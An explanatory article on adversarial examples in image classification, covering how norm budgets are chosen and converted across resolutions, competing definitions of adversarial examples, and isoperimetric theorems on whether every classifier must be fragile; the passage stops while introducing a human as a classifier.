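# Are adversarial examples unavoidable in high-dimensional image classification? Distances between classes and the meaning of norm budgets

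## Background: images as points, perturbations as distances

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, where a model assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, the alteration is often so faint that a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. Researchers have worked for more than a decade on training classifiers that withstand such changes, with partial success, and they disagree about why it is hard. Some argue that no classifier could be safe, because an image has thousands of coordinates and, in a space with that many dimensions, almost every point lies near the edge of whatever region contains it. Others answer that cat photographs and truck photographs are much further apart than the alterations can move them, so a robust classifier should exist even if nobody has trained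 one yet. Both arguments depend heavily on how distance is measured.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought the effect into deep-learning research at the end of 2013 with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation procedure to search for small changes to an image that would alter a network's label, and found them reliably. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals by eye. The same altered picture often fooled other networks too, even ones with a different architecture or different training images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) lists these results and adds that many readers thought they showed a flaw specific to deep networks, although much simpler linear classifiers have the same problem.

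### Points, regions and boundaries

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the intensity of red, green and blue. These are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. Together, the numbers are the coordinates of a single point in a d-dimensional space, where d is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels. CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so d is 3,072. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, d is 150,528.

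Since every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, the possible images of a given size fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length one. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove one of the impossibility results on the grid of points in this cube that a fixed number of bits can represent. Almost every image in the cube is static, so choosing each coordinate at random produces something that looks like the screen of an untuned television.

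A classifier labels every point of the cube, including those that look like static. A neural network computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. This divides the cube into regions, one for each label. The decision boundary consists of the points where the two highest scores tie, and it is a surface of dimension d − 1. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, studied the regions of a network trained on ImageNet. In each of three settings, they took 1,000 pairs of points with the same label and looked for a continuous path between the two points that stayed in the region. They always found one, even when one endpoint was random noise that a small perturbation had pushed into the class. The region that a network labels "puma" therefore seems to be connected, and it contains many images that don't show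 pumas.

### Two ways to measure a change

A perturbation is a list of d changes, one for each coordinate, and a norm turns that list into a single size. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any coordinate.

Raising every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level, 1/255, produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 0.004 and an L2 norm of 0.22. The same change to a 224 by 224 image has the same L-infinity norm, but its L2 norm is 1.5 because the image has more coordinates. If a single coordinate changes from 0 to 1, both norms equal 1 at either size. An L-infinity limit thus caps the change to each coordinate but allows all of them to change, whereas an L2 limit caps the total squared change, which an attacker can divide into many faint changes or a few strong ones. Dividing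 the squared L2 norm by d gives the mean squared distortion, which can be compared across resolutions. For the one-grey-level change, it is 0.000015 at both sizes.

The norm budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation an attack may use, measured in a stated norm. A common value on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Write x for the clean image and x′ for a perturbed image within the budget. Let f be the classifier and c the true labelling. Everybody agrees that f(x′) has to differ from something, but Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different answers in the literature as to what:

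- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier labels the perturbed image differently from the clean one. True labels play no part.
- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The perturbed image lands on a point where the classifier is wrong about that very point.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The output on the perturbed image differs from the true label of the original.

The definitions coincide when the classifier labels the clean image correctly and the perturbation does not change the true label. Then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are all the same label, so comparing f(x′) with any of them gives the same result. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) say in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both conditions are roughly true in practice for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the definitions are nearly equivalent in that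 case.

The choice of definition matters for theorems about every possible classifier. A perfect classifier, which agrees with the true labelling at every point of the cube, has no error region, so under the error-region definition it has no adversarial examples at any budget. Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, it has them once the budget is large enough to turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after changes to only 20 pixels. A perfect classifier labels both images correctly, but the altered digit is still an adversarial example under these two definitions. Impossibility theorems that use either of them can therefore cover perfect classifiers, while theorems that use the error region have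 to assume that the classifier already makes some mistakes.

The definitions can also give very different numbers for an imperfect classifier. Diochnos and colleagues compare them on random bit strings, where the true label is "yes" only if certain bits are all on. Suppose the true label depends on 2 bits, but the classifier outputs "yes" only if those 2 and 18 others are all on. In a random string about 10 of the 20 are off, so changing the prediction takes about 10 flips on average. Causing an error takes only one flip on average, because turning on the 2 bits that determine the label makes the true answer "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no". Measured by prediction change, the classifier looks robust, even though it is wrong on about a quarter of unperturbed strings.

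Experimenters mostly report robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. This measure follows the corrupted-instance definition, so predictions must be correct as well as stable. A model that outputs "cat" for every input is perfectly stable, but its robust accuracy on the ten equal classes of CIFAR-10 is 10%. If a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on half of those, its robust accuracy is at most 45%.

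Researchers can't measure a model's robust accuracy by trying every point within the budget. For some models, a mathematical certificate guarantees a minimum. For others, researchers run attacks, which are algorithms that search for harmful perturbations, and count the images on which the search fails. This count gives only an upper bound, because a better search might succeed on more of those images. For this reason, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a leaderboard that runs the same ensemble of attacks on every model. Its maintainers still invite tests with attacks tailored to particular models, since the standard attacks may overestimate robustness.

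### Three distances

The **boundary distance** is the distance from an image to the nearest point that the model labels differently. In L2 it is the length of the shortest straight line to the decision boundary, which meets the boundary at a right angle where the boundary is smooth. Attacks give upper bounds on this distance, and better attacks give tighter bounds. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 set-up, *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports a median of 0.15 with an older method and 0.10 with its own. The lower figure is less than half the size of the one-grey-level change above. However, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the boundary as close in only a few directions and further away in most.

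The **dataset distance** is the distance from an image to the nearest image in a dataset with a different label, and it doesn't depend on any model. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured it in L-infinity for several datasets and found a smallest value of 0.212 within the CIFAR-10 training set. If a model correctly labels two images of different classes, the straight line between them must cross the decision boundary, so at least one of the images has a boundary distance of no more than half the distance between them. Classes whose closest members are at least 2r apart, called r-separated in the paper, leave room for a boundary at least r from both. A dataset is a sample, and collecting more images can only shrink the gap between classes or leave it unchanged.

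Tramèr and colleagues define an image's **human-label distance** as the size of the smallest change that would make a person put it in a different class, excluding images that a person could not label at all. In one ImageNet photograph, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. In another, they replaced a hermit crab with a strawberry, a change with a norm of 22. The human-label distances for these photographs are therefore at most 19 and 22, and may be much smaller. Finding the true minimum would require a human judge at every step of the search. Replacing the judge with a distance measure would not be easy either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

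If the labels are right, a person would label a dataset image of another class differently, so the human-label distance cannot exceed the dataset distance. Adversarial examples are disturbing because their boundary distance is far below the human-label distance. A perfect classifier's boundary lies exactly where the true label changes, so any theorem that caps the boundary distance of every classifier must also cap the distance at which the true label changes.

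### A worked example: mean brightness

Suppose each coordinate of an image is a random number drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The image's true class is "bright" if the mean of its coordinates is above one half and "dark" otherwise. The classifier uses this same rule, so it classifies every image correctly.

The boundary is the flat surface on which the coordinates add up to d/2. The shortest way across it is to change all coordinates by the same amount, and the distance works out as

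distance = |sum of coordinates − d/2| / √d.

Each coordinate has a variance of 1/12, so the sum has a variance of d/12. Dividing the sum by √d reduces the variance to 1/12, so the signed distance to the boundary has a standard deviation of √(1/12), or about 0.29. About 95% of random images therefore lie within 0.57 of the boundary at any resolution.

Random images, however, are far apart. The squared difference between two independent coordinates averages 1/6, so the distance between two random images is about √(d/6).

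| Image size | d | Standard deviation of distance to boundary (L2) | Distance between two random images (L2) | Change per coordinate that moves an image 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.29 | 11.4 | 2.6 grey levels |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.29 | 22.6 | 1.3 grey levels |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.29 | 158 | 0.2 grey levels |

So a perfect classifier has an adversarial example within a tiny distance of nearly every image under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but has none under the error-region definition. The nearby adversarial examples can't be inferred from the dataset distance. In a sample of 60,000 random images of CIFAR-10 size, the closest bright and dark pair would be about 21 apart, by a rough calculation. A boundary could keep a distance of ten from every image in that sample, but it would not be the boundary that classifies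 new images correctly.

Random noise is much less effective than a deliberate change because most of it runs parallel to the boundary. To shift a CIFAR-sized image by 0.29 towards the boundary, noise typically needs an L2 norm of about 16, or roughly 0.29 in every coordinate, which is enough to obscure any picture. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove that for linear classifiers the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations grows in proportion to √d.

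The brightness rule comes within a constant factor of Dai and Gifford's limit, which holds for every classifier on the space of all images, so it is not an unusually bad rule. For L2, the constant depends on the number of grey levels. Dai and Gifford use the rule to show that their limit could not be much tighter.

None of this carries over directly to photographs. The short distances arise because the coordinates of a random image are independent and their fluctuations cancel, so at CIFAR-10 size its mean brightness is hardly ever more than 0.015 from one half. In photographs, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and mean brightness varies widely, from night scenes to snowfields. A photograph with a mean brightness of 0.4 lies 0.1 × √d from the boundary, a distance that grows from 5.5 at 32 by 32 pixels to 39 at 224 by 224. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also estimate that real image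 classes occupy an extremely small part of the cube, so a statement that holds for most points in the cube may not hold for any photograph.

The choice of classifier also matters, even when the images and d stay the same. In a toy task from the same 2015 paper by Fawzi and colleagues, each image contains either one vertical or one horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier that adds up the brightness makes no errors, yet an almost invisible change flips its output. A quadratic classifier that detects the line's direction, which they worked out for four-pixel images, also makes no errors, but flipping its output requires a visible change to the line.

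## What a norm budget means

Researchers pick a norm budget that they believe is too small to change what a picture shows. On CIFAR-10 the usual choices, set by convention, are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and most published claims about robust classifiers apply to one of these two values. Two budgets with similar-looking numbers can allow very different changes to the same image.

### Where the budgets came from

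The first experiments set no norm budget. For each image, Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and searched for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that would produce it, while keeping every coordinate between 0 and 1. They reported the L2 norm divided by √d, which is the root-mean-square change per coordinate. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the average over 64 photographs was 0.0065, or 1.7 grey levels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with d = 784, the averages for six models ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, or about 15 to 36 grey levels.

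These numbers measure how fragile the models were. Szegedy and colleagues never named a size at which a perturbation stops being small. Fawzi and colleagues later inferred from the MNIST results that the working threshold must have been roughly 0.1 per coordinate. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) kept the same approach. It uses mean squared distortion itself, and counts a training method as successful if the remaining adversarial examples have a higher distortion.

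The original argument for the L-infinity norm was about precision. A digital image usually stores 8 bits per coordinate, so it discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concludes that a perturbation whose every element is smaller than that should not change a classifier's output, at least where the classes are well separated. A limit on the L-infinity norm expresses this naturally because it caps the change to each coordinate. The cap also makes attacks easy to compute. For a linear classifier, the most damaging perturbation moves every coordinate by the full cap, ε, up or down according to the sign of that coordinate's weight. The fast gradient sign method, introduced in the same paper, applies this rule to a neural network by using the sign of the gradient instead of the sign of the weight.

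Taken literally, the precision argument covers only changes of less than half a grey level, which disappear when someone saves the image. The paper's ImageNet example stays close to this limit, with an ε of 0.007 that equals the smallest bit on the network's own input scale. For MNIST, however, the budget is 0.25, or 64 grey levels, which the paper justifies on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink and people can still read the digits after such a change. The paper that introduced the precision argument therefore relied on human legibility when it needed a larger budget. A budget of 8/255 also depends on legibility, since it is eight times the precision of the file.

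By 2018 the budget for CIFAR-10 had nearly settled. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports L-infinity distances on a 0 to 1 scale and gives 0.031 as the equivalent of 8/256, though it still reports L2 as a root-mean-square change. ImageNet budgets were larger. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) lists the budget for which each defence it covers was designed. Two CIFAR-10 defences used 8/255, and a third, which came with a mathematical certificate, used 2/255. Three ImageNet defences used 16/255.

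In 2020, Croce and colleagues then set their leaderboard's budgets at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. They took these thresholds from earlier papers, on the understanding that the true label should not change within them. They set no L2 budget for ImageNet, so the conversions below use 3 as an example. Small discrepancies remained after the standardisation. The maintainers note on RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* that several research groups had used 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255.

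These are still the benchmark's values. Croce and colleagues' page for its software package, which lists models published as late as 2024, has the same two budgets for CIFAR-10 and uses 4/255 in its ImageNet example. As of August 2025, the project's code had last changed in March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

### Converting one norm into the other

A perturbation's L2 norm is between 1 and √d times its L-infinity norm. The two norms are equal when only one coordinate changes, and the L2 norm is √d times as large when all coordinates change by the same amount.

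The images within an L-infinity budget form a cube centred on the original image, and those within an L2 budget form a ball. The cube's corners are far from its centre in L2 distance. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 coordinates at a corner differs from the original by 8/255, so the L2 distance is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. The fast gradient sign method always lands on a corner unless it has to clip a coordinate to the valid pixel range.

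| Setting | Budget | Change per coordinate if all change equally | L2 norm of the largest perturbation | Mean squared distortion of that perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 8 grey levels | 1.74 | 0.00098 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 2.3 grey levels | 0.5 | 0.000081 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224, L-infinity | 4/255 | 4 grey levels | 6.1 | 0.00025 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224, L2 (example) | 3 | 2.0 grey levels | 3 | 0.000060 |

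The L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 therefore allows perturbations more than three times as large in L2 norm as the L2 budget does, but it also forbids some that the L2 budget allows. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one coordinate by half its range, or 127 grey levels, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Alternatively, the attacker can change 254 coordinates, about 8% of the image, by 8 grey levels each. A model can withstand one kind of perturbation and fail on the other, so a robustness figure is close to meaningless unless the norm is given.

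In an appendix, Fawzi and colleagues discuss which norm better excludes real changes of class, replying to a 2015 lecture by Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers behind the precision argument. Goodfellow had pointed out that an L2 budget of 3.96 on MNIST is enough to turn a natural 3 into a natural 7. He divided 3.96 by √784 to get an L-infinity budget of 0.14, found that this budget blocked earlier attempts to change a digit's class, and concluded that L-infinity was the better norm.

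Fawzi and colleagues call this comparison unfair because a cube that just fits inside a ball fills almost none of it. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the cube fills less than one part in 10^960 of the ball's volume. They suggest comparing a cube and a ball of equal volume instead. In high dimensions, the ball's radius is then about 0.48 × √d times the L-infinity budget, so Goodfellow's L2 budget should be compared with an L-infinity budget of about 0.3. For an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the formula gives an L2 radius of 0.84. Equal volume is itself a debatable standard, since an attacker needs only one harmful point, regardless of how much space surrounds it.

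They still think L-infinity probably suits MNIST, where changing the class means turning ink into paper. Their counterexample is a set of pictures of a basketball, a soccer ball and an umbrella, drawn in grey pixels of about 0.9 that stand out only faintly from white. No two of these pictures are more than 0.11 apart in L-infinity, so a budget of 0.11 is enough to turn the basketball into the soccer ball. An L2 budget covering the same volume of image space does not allow that change. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the right norm depends on the task.

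Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, make a related criticism of the L-infinity norm, which they call a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". Changing only the top left pixel by ε gives the same L-infinity norm as changing every pixel by ε, although an observer would hardly judge the two changes equal. The L2 norm distinguishes them but has its own weakness when image size varies.

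### The same budget at different resolutions

Enlarging an image and its perturbation by copying each pixel into a square block of pixels leaves the result looking the same, but the L2 norm of the perturbation grows in proportion to the image's side length.

Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, using interpolation and a little added noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The two perturbations looked equally strong to the eye, and dividing them by √d gives similar values, 0.164 and 0.155. Comparing the raw norms directly would make the high-resolution classifier seem nearly seven times as robust.

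The next table applies the same arithmetic to fixed budgets. Its last row gives the norm of a local change that repaints an object covering 1% of the picture, moving each of the object's coordinates by 0.3, or about 77 grey levels.

| | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour | 224 × 224, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly | 4.6 grey levels | 2.3 grey levels | 0.3 grey levels |
| L2 budget of 3, spread evenly | 27 grey levels | 14 grey levels | 2.0 grey levels |
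| L2 norm of repainting 1% of the picture | 0.84 | 1.66 | 11.6 |

In an ordinary image file of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker could not spread an L2 budget of 0.5 evenly across all 150,528 coordinates, because rounding would erase the changes. The attacker could instead change about 16,000 coordinates by one grey level each. The budget at this size would have to be 3.5 to give the same mean squared distortion as 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

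An L2 budget of 3 is more than enough to repaint the small object in a 32 by 32 image, but far too little to do so at 224 by 224. At the larger size, perturbations whose L2 norms match to within a few per cent can still look very different to people. An attacker could use the budget to change every coordinate in a 17 by 17 pixel square by 0.1, which might be visible as a faint patch covering 0.6% of the picture, or to turn three black pixels white. The same budget also allows an even change of two grey levels across the whole image, which nobody would notice.

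The claim that "every image has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of 1" is strong for a tiny image and much stronger for a large photograph. Dividing the distance by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, corrects for image size when the perturbation covers the whole image. When the change is local, the resulting average includes the unchanged coordinates and so understates how much the others changed.

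### A single budget or the whole curve

Dong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. The first fixes a budget and looks for a perturbation within it that makes the model as wrong as possible. This shows whether the attack succeeds on each image within that budget. The second, which Szegedy and colleagues used, looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, and so estimates the image's distance to the decision boundary.

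Researchers can calculate the first kind of result from the second. Once they have an estimated boundary distance for every correctly labelled test image, they can count how many exceed any given ε, which gives an estimate of robust accuracy at that budget. Plotted against ε, these estimates form a curve that starts at the ordinary accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Fixed-budget attacks can also produce the curve, but only after many runs. Dong and colleagues repeatedly halve the range of possible budgets for each image until they find the lowest one at which the attack works. The two kinds of attack also work well together. The standard ensemble that Croce and colleagues use contains three fixed-budget attacks and one that minimises the norm, and each attack tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed.

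A robust accuracy on a leaderboard is one point on this curve, and the ranking of two models can reverse at another point. Suppose model A labels 90% of test images correctly, and each of those images lies 0.6 from the boundary in L2. Model B labels 80% correctly, with half of those images at a distance of 0.3 and the other half at 1.2. At the standard budget of 0.5, A has a robust accuracy of 90% and B has 40%. At a budget of 1, A falls to 0% and B stays at 40%. B's correctly labeled images also have a larger average distance, 0.75 against 0.6, so ranking the models by average distance would put B first, even though A is far ahead on the leaderboard.

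Dong and colleagues found such reversals when they ran 15 attacks against 16 models. Which of two defences did better could depend on the budget or the number of attack steps. They therefore recommend also plotting accuracy against the attacker's effort. The curve against ε matters more for whether adversarial examples are unavoidable. Any accurate classifier must fail at some budget, so the dispute is about how large a budget a classifier could withstand while remaining accurate.

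### Small compared with what?

Fawzi and colleagues proposed a measure of perturbation size that, unlike a grey level or a square root of d, is tied to the classes a model is supposed to separate. For each training image, they find the nearest training image of the opposite class and record the L2 distance. The average of these distances, κ, is the typical L2 change needed to turn an image into a real example of the other class. On this view, a classifier is not robust if the average distance from an image to its decision boundary is far below κ.

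They scaled every image to an L2 norm of 1 and computed κ for two tasks. It was 0.72 for handwritten 4s and 5s and 0.39 for the airplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10. They then trained several support vector machines, an older type of classifier than neural networks, on each task. On the digits, a linear classifier had an average boundary distance of 0.08, or 11% of κ, and the most robust of the others reached 0.32, or 44%. On the photographs, all five classifiers had average distances between 0.03 and 0.06, at most about 15% of κ, even though four of them were right roughly 85% of the time.

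To turn κ into a budget, Fawzi and colleagues assume that a perturbation one tenth its size leaves the true label unchanged. The fraction is a guess, and their own results show how much the assessment of a classifier depends on it. The linear digit classifier, which they describe as highly non-robust, is slightly above the resulting threshold of 0.072.

Because of the scaling, a κ of 0.39 cannot be compared directly with an L2 budget of 0.5, but a rough conversion is possible. If the coordinates of a CIFAR-10 photograph have a root-mean-square value of one half, its L2 norm is about 28, and a κ of 0.39 corresponds to a distance of about 11. The one-tenth test then sets a limit of about 1.1. By this estimate, the field's two standard budgets for CIFAR-10 give different results. The L2 budget of 0.5 is about 5% of the distance and passes easily, while the corner of the 8/255 cube, at an L2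 distance of 1.74, is about 16% and fails.

Still, κ probably overstates how far an image can change before a person would label it differently, and taking a tenth of it only partly corrects this. κ is an average distance to the nearest photograph of another class, which usually differs in background, lighting and pose as well as in the object. A much smaller edit might change a person's label. The average also doesn't show how close the closest pairs are, and it would be smaller if the researchers had used more than 1,000 training photographs. Later work measured both the minimum and average distances between classes on full datasets.

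### Attackers who ignore the norm

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) objects that real attackers are not bound by norms. Someone who wants to get a banned photograph past an upload filter can crop it, mirror it, add a border or take another photograph. The filter's operator never sees the original, so the attacker gains little from staying close to it. Many such changes leave the image recognisable to a person but are very large in both norms. In an extreme case, shifting a chequerboard of one-pixel squares by one pixel leaves a chequerboard but flips every coordinate between black and white. This is the largest possible perturbation, with an L2 norm of about 55 at CIFAR-10 size.

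If this is right, high robust accuracy at 8/255 gives little assurance to anyone who runs a filter. Croce and colleagues give an example on their software page, where they report testing four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. A standard model, with no robustness to L-infinity attacks, labelled 74% of the images correctly. Three models trained to resist such attacks labelled 39%, 31% and 22% correctly. The maintainers add that this kind of training helps on average over the full collection of corruptions, so fog is an unfavourable case. Still, the result shows that robustness inside the cube need not extend to ordinary changes outside it.

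Nobody should expect a norm budget to cover every harmless change to a picture. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small norm-bounded perturbations as "necessary but not sufficient", and list research on wider sets of changes, such as rotations, colour shifts and perturbations of a network's internal representation. A classifier that gets every harmless variant of a picture right must also get the faintest variants right. A norm ball is a set of faint variants that researchers can define exactly and search thoroughly, so a model that fails on these also fails the wider test.

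That reply holds under two conditions. The true label has to stay the same throughout the ball, which the choice of budget is supposed to ensure, and the attacker has to be able to make the faint changes. A person who can only put stickers on a road sign does not control individual pixels, and a classifier could withstand every possible sticker while failing inside the ball. For security in a particular setting, the norm test may therefore be too strict, because it includes changes the attacker cannot make, and also too weak, because it leaves out larger changes the attacker can make. The reply is still strong enough for the question of whether robust classifiers can exist at all. If geometry forced every accurate classifier to fail within a tiny ball, no broader kind of robustness that includes the ball would be possible either.

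In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model labels an image correctly after a random, rather than worst-case, perturbation within the norm ball. They argue that this is often closer to what users need, since many applications can tolerate a small remaining risk. In their comparison of 229 models, training against worst-case attacks usually improved this probability too, whereas methods designed to raise the probability improved worst-case robustness less. The measure is useful for sensor noise, but it doesn't show how close images are to the decision boundary. The mean-brightness classifier, for instance, would label almost all randomly perturbed images correctly, even at a budget large enough for a deliberate perturbation to change the label of nearly every image.

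## Theorems that hold for every classifier on the space of all images

The broadest impossibility theorems assume nothing about how a classifier works or was trained. Any classifier divides the cube of possible images into regions, and the theorems show that almost all of a region's volume lies close to its edge. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem of this kind for images with continuous pixel values, and Dai and Gifford proved another for images as computers store them. Both use the same geometry, but Dai and Gifford count every storable image equally, whereas Shafahi and colleagues weight each image by how likely it is to occur.

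### The isoperimetric argument

If the region that a classifier labels "cat" fills at most half the cube, everything outside it fills at least half. Expanding the outside by ε means adding every point within distance ε of it. The added points are cat images that an attacker can push out of the region with a perturbation no larger than ε. Cat images that the expansion doesn't reach are safe. If the expanded outside fills 99% of the cube, safe cat images fill at most 1%, whatever the shape of the region.

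The argument therefore needs a lower bound on how much a set grows when expanded, which an isoperimetric inequality provides. In the classical version, a ball has the smallest surface area of all shapes with a given volume, so adding a thin layer increases its volume the least.

Shafahi and colleagues begin with points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, because mathematicians know which set grows least there. Among all sets covering at least half the sphere, it is the half sphere. Expanding it by ε, measured along the surface, leaves uncovered at most

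√(π/8) × exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

of the sphere. With d = 3,072, an ε of 0.052 leaves 1%. Such a small step is enough because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a random point's height above the equator is typically about 1/√d, or 0.018, and a belt a few times that wide takes in almost everything. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure: nearly all of the volume lies close to every set that holds at least half of it.

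The space of all images is a cube, and no single shape in a cube always grows least when expanded, so Shafahi and colleagues start from the bell curve. They draw d independent numbers from a bell curve with variance 1 and replace each by its percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1, which gives a uniformly random point in the cube. This replacement shrinks every distance to at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, of its original length. Expanding a set by ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as much as expanding the corresponding set of original vectors by about 2.5ε. For those vectors, the set that grows least is everything on one side of a flat surface, and the part it doesn't reach is the tail of the bell curve.

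For ε = 1, the tail starts at 2.5 standard deviations and holds 0.6% of the probability. So if a region fills at most half the cube, no more than 0.6% of the cube can lie inside it and more than 1 from its edge. This limit does not depend on d, whereas opposite corners of the cube are √d apart, which is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

### Counting stored images

Dai and Gifford treat every possible digital image as a vertex of a graph, with an edge between two images if they differ in exactly one coordinate. For black-and-white images of 3 by 3 pixels, the graph has 512 vertices, each with nine neighbours. It is called a Hamming graph because the number of steps between two images is their Hamming distance, the number of coordinates in which they differ. L. H. Harper published an isoperimetric inequality for such graphs in 1999.

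The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a class holds at most half of all images, and a share r of it is safe against changes to k coordinates. Expand the safe images by k steps. Every image reached must still belong to the class, since that is what "safe" means. But if k is large enough, Harper's inequality makes the expanded set more than 1/r times as large as the safe set, and therefore larger than the whole class. It follows that less than a share r of the class is safe against

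2 + √(½ ln(2/r)) × √d

coordinate changes. The same number is a bound in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because no coordinate can change by more than 1. Its square root is a bound in L2.

The theorem covers every non-empty class that contains at most half of all images. At most one class can be larger, and it would have to contain a great deal of static. *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers* (Dai and Gifford, ICLR 2023) states this size limit in its abstract.

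For L2 they have a second bound, which is tighter at ordinary bit depths:

√(2 ln(2/r)) + 2√d / 2^b,

where b is the number of bits per coordinate. To find the distance within which 99% of a class can be changed, set r to 0.01. The first term is then 3.26. With 8 bits, the second term is 0.43 at CIFAR-10 size and 3.03 at 224 by 224, giving totals of 3.7 and 6.3.

| Enough to change the label of 99% of a class | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour | 224 × 224, colour |
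|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates changed | 47 (6%) | 92 (3%) | 633 (0.4%) |
| L2 norm, 1 bit per coordinate | 6.9 | 9.6 | 25 |
| L2 norm, 8 bits per coordinate | 3.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| L2 norm, unlimited bits | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| For comparison: L2 distance between two random images with many grey levels | 11.4 | 22.6 | 158 |

For 8-bit images, the bound on the distance to the edge of a class is 16% of the distance between two random images at CIFAR-10 size and 4% at 224 by 224 pixels. Dai and Gifford prove that this ratio goes to zero as images grow, in every norm of the family they study.

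These distances are larger than the budgets that experimenters use. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about a seventh of 3.7, and an L2 budget of 3 at 224 by 224 is less than half of 6.3. At a budget of 0.5, Dai and Gifford's formula does not rule out any level of robustness, because the bit-depth term alone accounts for 0.43.

However, their constant could be smaller. Their proof of the second L2 bound starts from an inequality for the cube that contains a factor of √(2π), and then drops the factor. Keeping it would lower the 3.26 to 1.03 and the two totals to about 1.5 and 4.1, which are still above the budgets.

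The limit can't grow much more slowly with image size and still hold for every classifier, because the mean-brightness rule already comes close to it. On one-bit images of 224 by 224 pixels, a bell-curve estimate puts 1% of the rule's "dark" class at least 500 coordinate changes from the boundary, and the limit is 633. Both numbers grow in proportion to √d. A limit that grew only with the logarithm of d would be false for this rule, so proving one would require an assumption about the particular classifier.

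Bit depth matters because the best attack on the brightness rule changes every coordinate by the same tiny amount, which may be too small for a file to store. With unlimited grey levels, 1% of the class lies more than 0.74 from the boundary in L2. For a 224 by 224 image, that is half an 8-bit grey level per coordinate. An attacker restricted to 8 bits has to change about half the coordinates by a full level, which raises the L2 norm to 1.06. With one bit, every change is a jump from black to white and the norm is 22. More bits therefore reduce L2 robustness, but only down to a limit. Dai and Gifford suspect that the bit-depth term in their bound grows too fast with image size, and leave a better version to future work.

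### A person as a classifier

The theorem covers any rule that assigns labels to images, so Dai and Gifford apply it to people. They imagine a person in a room who looks at each image on a monitor and chooses one label or none. If an image comes up again, a stored record supplies the earlier answer, so the same image always gets the same label. Someone could build this setup, and it divides the image space into classes like any other classifier.

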